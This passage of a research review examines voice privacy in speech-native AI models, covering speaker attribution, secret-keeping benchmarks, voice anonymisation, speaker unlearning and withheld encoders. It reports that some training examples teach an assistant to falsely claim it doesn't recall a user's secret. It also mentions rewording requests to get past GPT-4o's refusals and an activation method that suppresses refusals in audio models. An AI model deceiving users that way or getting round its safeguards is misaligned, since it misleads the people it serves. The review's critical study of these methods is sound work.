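R_answer rewards a correct answer, and R_format rewards the required layout. The other three terms score the transcript on giving each speaker the right words, finding the right number of speakers and putting their turns in the right order. If the true order is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and the model writes 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, four of the five labels match in sequence, so R_order is 0.8.

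When the researchers left the swapped voices out of training, A2R got 43% of pairs right instead of 60%. Training with the swapped voices also carried over to new tasks. In one, two people describe their tastes, then a voice matching one of theirs asks a question such as "What is my favourite city?" A2R answered 97.7% correctly, compared with 61.3% for the original model. It scored 98% on 50 of these conversations that volunteers re-recorded.

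Numbered labels also worked better than descriptions. When Lee and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the model tried to tell speakers apart by phrases such as "high pitch" and could confuse them. A model can therefore do this kind of work without naming speakers or describing their voices.

The training had two drawbacks. After it, A2R refused 96.35% of harmful requests in a standard safety test, down from 99.42%. The researchers had also cloned the voices of people in published recordings without asking them. They acknowledge that a licence to use a recording is not consent to clone the speaker's voice, and they restrict access to the synthetic audio.

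### Keeping secrets in a shared home

Suppose a woman tells the kitchen assistant that she is worried about a medical scan, and that evening her son asks it whether anyone has mentioned the hospital. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang et al., ICLR 2026) tests whether models handle such situations properly. It contains 7,107 test items in English and Chinese, at three levels of difficulty, with synthetic voices and invented secrets.

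At the easiest level, the speaker orders the model to tell nobody, and it should refuse anyone who asks, including her. At the next, she says something like "Let's keep this between us", so it should answer her but not anyone else. At the hardest, she gives no instruction, and the model has to work out that a medical worry is private.

The table gives accuracy in English. In the first row, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the conversation as text with correct speaker labels, so its score shows roughly how well it could do if it never confused two voices.

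| Model | "Tell nobody" | "Between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, labelled text | 97.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4% | 76.1% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.9% | 66.1% | 55.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0% | 49.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4% | 48.3% | 50.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 26.9% | 49.9% | 48.4% |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1% | 83.9% | 77.6% |

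The researchers tested four more open models. At the two harder levels, all seven scored between 48% and 53% in both languages, about the same as tossing a coin. Half of the questions at these levels come from the secret's owner and half from someone else, so

accuracy = (W + D) / 2

where W is the share of other people's questions for which the model withholds the secret, and D is the share of the owner's questions for which it discloses it. At the "between us" level, Kimi-Audio had a W of 72.6%. Its accuracy of 49.6% implies a D of 26.6%, so it also withheld the secret from its owner about 73% of the time. MiniCPM-o withheld it from each about a quarter of the time. One model was secretive and the other talkative, but neither treated the owner differently from anyone else.

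The same formula casts doubt on one of the published results. After fine-tuning, Kimi-Audio reportedly reached 82.9% accuracy on the Chinese questions with no instruction, and had a W of 62.1%. With that W, its accuracy on an evenly split test could not have exceeded 81.1%, even if it had always answered the owner.

The open models could follow a conversation between several people. In English, they answered correctly between 86% and 97% of the time when one person stated a harmless fact and another asked about it. Some could also compare voices. GLM-4-Voice judged whether two clips had the same speaker with 74.4% accuracy, yet scored 50.0% at the "between us" level. Wang and colleagues report a strong correlation between comparing voices and keeping secrets, but it depends on Gemini's results. The seven open models ranged from 50% to 74% at comparing voices, and all were near chance at keeping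 secrets.

Fine-tuning Kimi-Audio raised its accuracy at the "between us" level from 49.6% to 83.9%. This fine-tuning updated the parts of the model that process sound, whereas A2R froze those parts and trained the language model. Without the general tasks in its training data, Kimi-Audio's error rate on a standard transcription test rose from 1.28% to 6.02%. On recordings by 18 volunteers, the fine-tuned model scored 87.7% at the "between us" level and 80.3% with no instruction, both in English.

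The fine-tuned model still makes more mistakes when voices are similar. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points when the other person sounded like the secret's owner, compared with 4.1 points when that person tried persuasion, such as claiming to be a relative or a doctor. Similar voices may be more common in a real home, where sisters or a father and son can sound alike.

Some training examples also teach the model to mislead. In one, a user describes a scar and orders the assistant to tell nobody, not even her. When someone asks about it later, the assistant is supposed to say it doesn't recall her mentioning it. This avoids revealing that there is a secret, as a plain refusal would, but it gives a false answer to a user who has forgotten her own instruction.

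This kind of privacy is in tension with the restriction on identifying speakers. To keep the woman's worry about her scan private, the assistant has to decide whether each new question comes from her. This is speaker verification, which GPT-4o usually refused to do in *SEA-SpeechBench*. A model that couldn't tell voices apart would have to share her worry with anyone who asked or withhold it from everyone, including her.

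The assistant can compare voices without stating the result, but its behaviour may still reveal it. If a man plays the assistant an anonymous recording of someone asking for his wife's secret, and the assistant answers, he learns that the voice probably matches hers.

### Recognising people who have agreed to it

A household could choose whose voices the assistant may recognise. Each person would consent and record a sample, and the device would store a speaker embedding made from it. When somebody spoke, a separate program would compare their voice with the stored embeddings and give the language model either the name of a close match or the label "unknown". The committee members could do the same for their blind colleague. The language model wouldn't need to recognise any voice from its training data, so the developer could still train it to refuse to name strangers.

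The *VoxPrivacy* results partly support this design. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 66.1% at the "between us" level when it had to identify the speaker itself, and 88.4% when it received correct speaker labels as text. A real program would sometimes supply the wrong label, so the gain would be smaller.

Mistakes also become more likely as more people enrol. If f is the chance of wrongly matching a stranger with one stored voice, the chance of matching him with at least one of n voices is

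1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

When Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that false matches and false rejections were equally common, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of 4.15%. At that rate, it would mistake a visitor for a member of a family of four about 16% of the time. At the 0.45% error rate that PatientDesk AI reported for its own voice check, the figure would be about 1.8%. Both calculations assume the comparisons are independent, but they suggest leaving the task of telling speakers apart to a dedicated program.

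Wang and colleagues object that such a system would have to either register every possible speaker or keep each user's history separate, which would make a shared assistant less useful. A less strict version could let anyone ask about the shopping list but discuss private matters only with registered speakers. It still couldn't help a guest who confides something on Monday and asks about it on Tuesday, unless it stored his voice too. Even checking whether he is registered means analysing his voice without his agreement, which may require consent under biometric privacy laws.

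Consent can also be pressured or faked. An employee may not feel free to refuse when her manager asks her to register for automatic meeting notes. A jealous husband might try to register his wife from an old voicemail, although the device could prevent this by requiring the speaker to say a newly chosen sentence, as PatientDesk does for its professional clones.

People may also agree to one use of their voice and then have it used for another. A woman who registers her voice so that the kitchen speaker can read out her calendar has not agreed to let her husband upload a recording from a café and ask whether she was there. The developer could try to prevent this by matching voices only in live conversation, but the husband could still play the recording aloud next to the kitchen speaker.

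## Can the ability be withheld instead of refused?

Developers can withhold part of the ability, but only a return to cascaded systems withholds it completely. In tests on two speech-native models, disguising a speaker's voice before the model received it made the speaker much harder to recognise but made the models' answers somewhat worse. Researchers have also trained speech synthesisers to stop copying particular people, but each person must supply a recording, and in one study the protection largely failed when the number of people reached 100.

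### The least-privilege argument

A model that refuses to name a newsreader may still have the information it needs to do so. He et al., who got GPT-4o to name public figures by rewording the request, argue that developers should limit what a model receives. They borrow the idea from the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each part of a system only the access its job requires. For example, a PDF reader doesn't need access to the microphone, and a bank teller who can see a customer's balance usually can't see the customer's credit history.

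Under this principle, a developer would first ask whether a product needs a speech-native model. An assistant that sets timers and turns off lights needs only the user's words, so a cascaded system, whose text model never receives the user's voice, would be enough.

A pronunciation tutor needs audio, because a transcript doesn't show where a learner put the stress. But it doesn't need the speaker's identity, so its developer should look for a way to remove that and keep the rest. In 2025, He and colleagues complained that nobody had systematically measured how much speech-native design improves most products, which makes it hard to judge when the extra access to audio is worth the risk.

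### Disguising the voice

Voice anonymisation changes the voice in a recording but keeps the words. The software separates what someone said from how their voice sounds, substitutes an invented speaker and generates the speech again. If a man asks "When's the next bus?", the model receives his question in the invented speaker's voice. *Your Voice Cloning System is Secretly a Voice Anonymizer* (2026) points out that cloning and anonymisation share this central step, and describes turning XTTSv2, an open cloning model, into an anonymiser.

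A developer could disguise the voices in a model's training data. A podcaster might introduce herself by name in every episode, but the data wouldn't pair that name with her real voice, so the model couldn't learn to connect them. This would probably do little to prevent imitation, since AudioLM could continue speech in the voices of people who weren't in its training data.

The alternative is to disguise voices during use, just before the model receives them. A report cited by He and colleagues describes a precedent in images, where GPT-4V received pictures with the faces already blurred. Users can't get around such a disguise by rewording a request, because the model never receives the information that was removed. The disguise should also limit accidental imitation. If the model ran past its own turn and continued in the user's voice, it would have only the invented voice to copy.

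Disguising a speaker's voice can also remove the emotion in it. According to *EASY* (2025), most anonymisers based on voice conversion neglect emotion. If the software removed the sarcastic tone from "Great, another late train", the model might take it for good news, as a cascaded system could. In *LiveAnon*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an anonymiser for live speech that is meant to avoid this loss. They report that, without any special training on emotion, it matches the emotion preservation of a version of an earlier system that receives separate emotional prompts.

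Anonymising the voice can also remove too little, depending on what the developer is worried about. *EASY* lists gender among the features that an anonymiser should leave unchanged. A model that receives only anonymised speech could therefore still recommend men for promotion more often than women, as GPT-4o did in one of He and colleagues' tests.

### Measuring what still leaks

In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how much a disguise hides and how serious its drawbacks are. They tested Moshi and their own reimplementation of SALM-Duplex, another model that can listen while it speaks. They trained speaker verification software on the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes speech.

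The researchers report the equal error rate, the software's error rate when it wrongly matches different people as often as it fails to match the same person. A rate near zero means the software can tell speakers apart almost perfectly from the hidden states, while 50% is no better than chance. They measured answer quality by scoring how closely the meaning of the model's written answers matched that of reference answers.

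| Model and form of input | Voice disguised? | Equal error rate | Answer quality | Successful turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi, audio tokens | No | 6.4% | 0.50 | 85% |
| Moshi, audio tokens | Yes | 36.9% | 0.39 | 72% |
| SALM-Duplex, audio tokens | No | 11.2% | 0.45 | 85% |
| SALM-Duplex, audio tokens | Yes | 41.0% | 0.39 | 68% |
| SALM-Duplex, continuous input | No | 28.5% | 0.59 | 97% |
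| SALM-Duplex, continuous input | Yes | 34.6% | 0.55 | 94% |

Disguising the voice raised the error rate in every case. It also lowered the quality of written answers by 7% to 22%. The quality of spoken answers from the token version of SALM-Duplex fell more, by 31%, from 0.29 to 0.20. The extra processing removed most of the models' speed advantage over real time. Moshi slowed from 17 times faster than real time to 1.6 times faster, although all the disguised versions still began to answer within about 0.8 seconds.

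In the undisguised rows, the tokens revealed much more about the speaker than the continuous input did, although Luo and colleagues had warned that continuous input preserves more acoustic detail. This seems to be because the encoders, which convert sound for the language model, had learned different tasks. The token encoders had learned to reconstruct speech accurately, which requires keeping the voice. The continuous encoder came from a speech recogniser, which has to identify the words but can discard much of what distinguishes one speaker's voice from another's.

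A developer who chooses a recogniser's encoder may therefore get some privacy without a separate anonymiser. SALM-Duplex also gave better answers with that encoder, but the encoder may not explain the whole difference, because Kuzmin and colleagues had to retrain the language model to work with tokens.

Even an error rate of 41% leaves something for an attacker to use. Suppose that each comparison between two recordings is right with probability p, and that someone makes n independent comparisons, with n an odd number, and takes the majority answer. The chance that the majority is right is

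Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. With p at 0.59, the majority would be right about 82% of the time after 25 comparisons and 97% after 101. Turns in one conversation aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller. Kuzmin and colleagues did find that privacy fell as conversations grew longer. On a scale where 1 means that an attacker can't link a speaker's recordings, disguised Moshi fell from 0.83 to 0.67 over ten turns, and disguised SALM-Duplex from 0.90 to 0.78.

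The real leakage may be higher, because the researchers used one fairly standard type of verification software and expect better attackers to extract more from the same hidden states. They also used recordings of people reading aloud, not talking. And they measured whether recordings could be matched to each other, which is easier than naming someone. A model's hidden states may still distinguish two strangers even when the model can't name a newsreader whose disguised voice no longer resembles the one in its training data.

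*Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) proposes a narrower change that removes particular people's identities from a speech recogniser's encoder. The method estimates the centre of each listed person's cluster of embeddings, then trains the encoder to push those embeddings away from it while keeping the words intelligible. An assistant with this encoder might be less able to recognise listed people, but the encoder would represent everyone else's voice as before.

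### Is it simpler just to train the model?

He and colleagues acknowledge the case for relying on refusal training. That one method can cover every kind of unsuitable request, whereas anonymisers and special encoders are extra parts that a developer has to build and maintain. Photographs also reveal who people are, and developers train image models to decline to name them, so a critic could fairly ask why voices need extra parts.

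In reply, He and colleagues point to how easily they got past GPT-4o's refusals. They also argue that sound is easier to filter than images. Software can reduce speech to a transcript, or alter its pitch and resonance while keeping the words, but it is harder to remove a person's identity from a photograph without defeating the photograph's purpose. People can also switch off a camera during a call, but they have to speak to use a voice assistant.

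Kuzmin and colleagues' results support the claim that filtering is possible, but it has a drawback that the reply doesn't mention. Some products also need the information that a filter removes. If an anonymiser gave every member of a family the same voice, their assistant couldn't tell who was speaking, so it couldn't keep a father's plans for a surprise party from his daughter. If the anonymiser instead gave each person a different invented voice and used it consistently, the assistant could tell them apart without their real voices, but it could also link everything that each of them said.

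The argument for withholding the ability is much stronger for a product that needs only the words people say, because such a product loses little. Developers who want one general assistant for language lessons, music and family life will find it harder to decide in advance what the model can do without.

### Teaching a synthesiser to forget a voice

Preventing a model from imitating a person's voice takes more than deleting their recordings from its training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* using VoiceBox, a speech synthesiser that reads text aloud in the voice of a three-second sample. They trained a new copy from scratch, leaving out ten speakers from the original training data. The new copy imitated those ten people almost as well as the original did, because it could still copy a stranger's voice from a sample.

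The researchers therefore trained the model to do something else when it received a sample of a listed voice. They call this speaker identity unlearning. They first gave a frozen copy of the original model a text with no voice sample, so it read the text in a random voice. They then gave the model in training the same text together with a sample of the listed voice, and adjusted its weights to produce the random voice. For everyone else, training continued as usual, with the person's own speech as the target. The combined loss was

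L = λ L_retain + (1 − λ) L_forget

with λ set to 0.2. L_retain is low when the model copies people it should still be able to copy, and L_forget is low when its response to a listed voice matches the random one.

The random target matters because a fixed change would be easier to reverse. If the model always raised a man's pitch by the same amount, anyone could lower it again and recover his voice.

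Kim and colleagues had about 20 minutes of recordings from each of the ten people and set aside five minutes of each for testing. To check what the model had retained, they used speakers who were not in its training data. Speaker verification software scored how closely each output matched the sample, and a speech recogniser counted errors in the words.

| Version of VoiceBox | Similarity, ten listed people | Similarity, other people | Word errors, listed people |
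|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Trained from scratch without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% |
| Pushed away from its old output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| Trained towards random voices | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The third row shows why a low similarity score isn't enough. Kim and colleagues rewarded that version for differing from the original model on the listed voices, and the high word error rate suggests that it learned to produce noise. The last version spoke clearly in other voices. In real recordings, pairs of different people averaged 0.09, and a quarter of them scored above 0.17, so 0.169 is within the normal range for strangers. Twenty-five listeners agreed with the software, rating the similarity of the listed voices at 4.44 out of 5 before the training and 1.28 after it.

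Unlearning one person's voice could also make the model worse at copying people who sound like them. Kim and colleagues tested people whose samples scored above 0.40 for similarity to a listed voice, and found that the model still copied them nearly as well as before, with a similarity of 0.622 compared with 0.637. If a woman's sister joins the list, the model should therefore still be able to copy the woman's voice, but someone might also use a recording of the woman to imitate her sister.

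### Later tests and longer lists

Results on other synthesisers are weaker. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) applied the same training to F5-TTS, an open model, using the original team's code. Similarity to the listed people fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, while similarity to other people fell from 0.678 to 0.549. Lee and colleagues were proposing a rival method, so they had less reason to make this one work well, but their result suggests the success with VoiceBox may not carry over to every model.

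Their own method, TruS, needs no training and only one recording of the person. It averages the model's internal activations for 30 other speakers and finds the direction S that leads from this average to the listed person's activation X. During generation, it takes the part of X that lies along that direction, multiplies it by a strength α and subtracts the result:

X′ = X − α (X · S) S

Foo and Lee used nearly the same operation to suppress refusals in audio models. For TruS, Lee and colleagues set α to 1.2, which removes that part completely and slightly reverses it. This reduced similarity from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it. Roughly three quarters of the original score remains, so the output may still sound much like the listed person. The emotional match between sample and output barely changed.

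TruS leaves everyone else's voice untouched because it acts only when the sample comes from a listed person. A real service would have to detect that for itself, and this detection can fail badly. In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) compared each sample with recordings of one listed speaker and substituted another voice when the similarity exceeded 0.86, the default threshold of their verification software. The output's similarity to the sample fell to 0.63 for both the listed speaker and everyone else, so the filter had evidently replaced almost every voice. When the researchers specified who was on the list, similarity for other people stayed at 0.87.

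Lertpetchpun and colleagues then tried retraining StyleTTS2, another synthesiser, to forget 1, 15 or 100 people. To measure success, they compared randomly chosen pairs of outputs, one for a retained speaker and one for a speaker to be forgotten, and calculated how often the retained speaker's output resembled its sample more closely than the other did. A score of 50% means the model imitates both groups equally closely.

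| Method | 1 person | 15 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 47% | 51% | 49% |
| Kim and colleagues' method, adapted | 71% | 66% | 53% |
| The new method, with an added penalty for resembling listed people | 95% | 76% | 64% |

The new method had its best result with a single listed speaker, but speech quality fell. The word error rate rose from 2.7% to 7.9%, and a program's estimate of naturalness dropped from 4.27 to 3.38 out of 5. With 100 listed speakers, the penalty helped less, possibly because pushing an output away from one listed voice moved it towards another.

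The researchers also warn that some outputs closely resembled a different person on the list, with average worst-case scores of 0.91 or more. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it looks, because the filter given the exact list used only unlisted people's voices, and its outputs still scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the same measure. Among 15 or 100 people, this verification software will usually rate someone as fairly similar by chance.

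### When requests arrive one at a time

People will ask to join the list at different times. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026), some of the researchers behind the VoiceBox study found that teaching the model to forget a new person brought back voices it had already forgotten. The training teaches the model to keep copying everyone who isn't on the current list. Once the developer deletes an earlier applicant's recordings, nothing in the new training marks her voice as an exception.

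The developer could keep her recordings and include them every time. But she may have asked to be forgotten under a law such as the GDPR, and the developer would then have to store her voice indefinitely to honour the request.

The 2026 study proposes a method, CORTIS, that works without the old recordings. For each new person, it changes only the weights that matter most for forgetting that person and least for earlier people and for speech in general. It also stores the main directions in which earlier training moved the weights, as the columns of a matrix U. From each new update δ, it removes any part that lies along those directions:

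δ ← δ − U Uᵀ δ

After five requests in a row, similarity to every listed person was below 0.18, on average 75% lower than with the original model. Five requests is a small number for a service with millions of users. CORTIS also keeps numerical summaries of each earlier person's recordings, and a regulator might ask whether those count as personal data.

These methods protect only people who know about the model and are willing to give its developer a recording. Kim and colleagues used about 15 minutes of training audio for each person, and even TruS needs one utterance. A plumber who has never heard of VoiceBox gets no protection, though a fraudster could copy his voice from his voicemail greeting. Restricting an assistant to preset voices protects him by default. Unlearning therefore makes more sense for services that sell voice cloning and need to exclude some people than for assistants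 that shouldn't copy anyone.

### Holding back the encoder

A developer can also publish a speech synthesiser without the part that turns a recording into a usable voice. Many cloning systems have an encoder that summarises a reference recording and a generator that produces speech from that summary. The developer can release the generator with ready-made summaries and keep the encoder private. Users can then choose among the supplied voices but can't add a new one from a recording, such as a neighbour's voicemail. Kyutai did this with its speech synthesiser, as did Microsoft with a later version of VibeVoice after withdrawing an earlier release in 2025.

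This also blocks honest uses. A patient who is losing his speech would have to ask the developer to make a summary of his voice, or use a different system.

Keeping the encoder private doesn't change the generator, which may still be able to produce the neighbour's voice if given the right summary. The protection therefore depends on nobody building a replacement encoder. In *RVCBench*, Jin, Liao and colleagues (2026) ran VibeVoice with reference recordings, but this doesn't show that anyone rebuilt the encoder, because copies of the earlier release could also use such recordings.

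A fraudster may not need a replacement for a withheld encoder, because other open systems accept a reference recording. Jin and colleagues tested 18 of these systems and found that most of the gain in similarity came within the first 8 to 12 seconds of the recording. A developer who withholds an encoder therefore limits only what people can do with that developer's model.

Withholding an encoder is harder with a speech-native assistant, which needs one to hear its user. GPT-4o also receives its approved voice as a recorded sample, so it must be able to turn recordings into voices. A developer could give the assistant an encoder from a speech recogniser for listening, as in SALM-Duplex, and build the approved voices into a separate speech generator. The generator would then receive only a reduced form of the user's voice. None of the studies here tested whether this design would stop accidental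 imitation.

Speakers can try to withhold their own voices too. Some tools add faint noise to a recording before its owner publishes it, to confuse cloning software. Jin and colleagues found that this substantially reduced cloning performance. The noise can't protect recordings that are already online without it.

### Once the weights are public

| Method | What it withholds | Main loss | When anyone can run the model |
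|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing, because the model keeps the ability | Some harmless requests | Users write the instructions and can retrain the model |
| Cascaded system | All sound, from the text model | Tone, accent and changes of speaker | The text model still can't process sound |
| Disguised input | Much of the speaker's identity | Some answer quality, possibly emotion | Users can leave out the disguise |
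| Speaker unlearning | The voices of listed people | Some speech quality, more with long lists | Enough audio can restore a voice |
| Held-back encoder | Copying from a recording | Cloning by consent | It works until someone builds a replacement |

Once a model's weights are published, users can bypass any protection that runs separately from the model. For example, they can run the model themselves and give it undisguised speech. Lertpetchpun and colleagues make the same point about filters and methods such as TruS. They prefer retraining because changes to the weights are included in the published model.

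Further training can reverse those changes. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim and colleagues simulated an attack by retraining the model on 15 minutes of speech from each of the ten listed people. Similarity rose from 0.169 to 0.735, slightly higher than before the unlearning. With one minute from each person, it stayed low, at 0.162. Kim and colleagues say that the 15-minute attack didn't fully restore the model, because the model lost much of its ability to copy anyone else, and that an attacker with that much audio could train an ordinary synthesiser instead. Both points are fair, but a listed radio presenter would still be vulnerable, because far more than 15 minutes of their speech is online.

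Disguising the voices in the training data might last longer than training the model to refuse. A model that had never learned to connect a newsreader's voice with her name could not identify her by voice however a user worded the request, even if he ran the model on his own computer. He would first have to train it on labelled recordings of her, and of each other person he wanted it to recognise.
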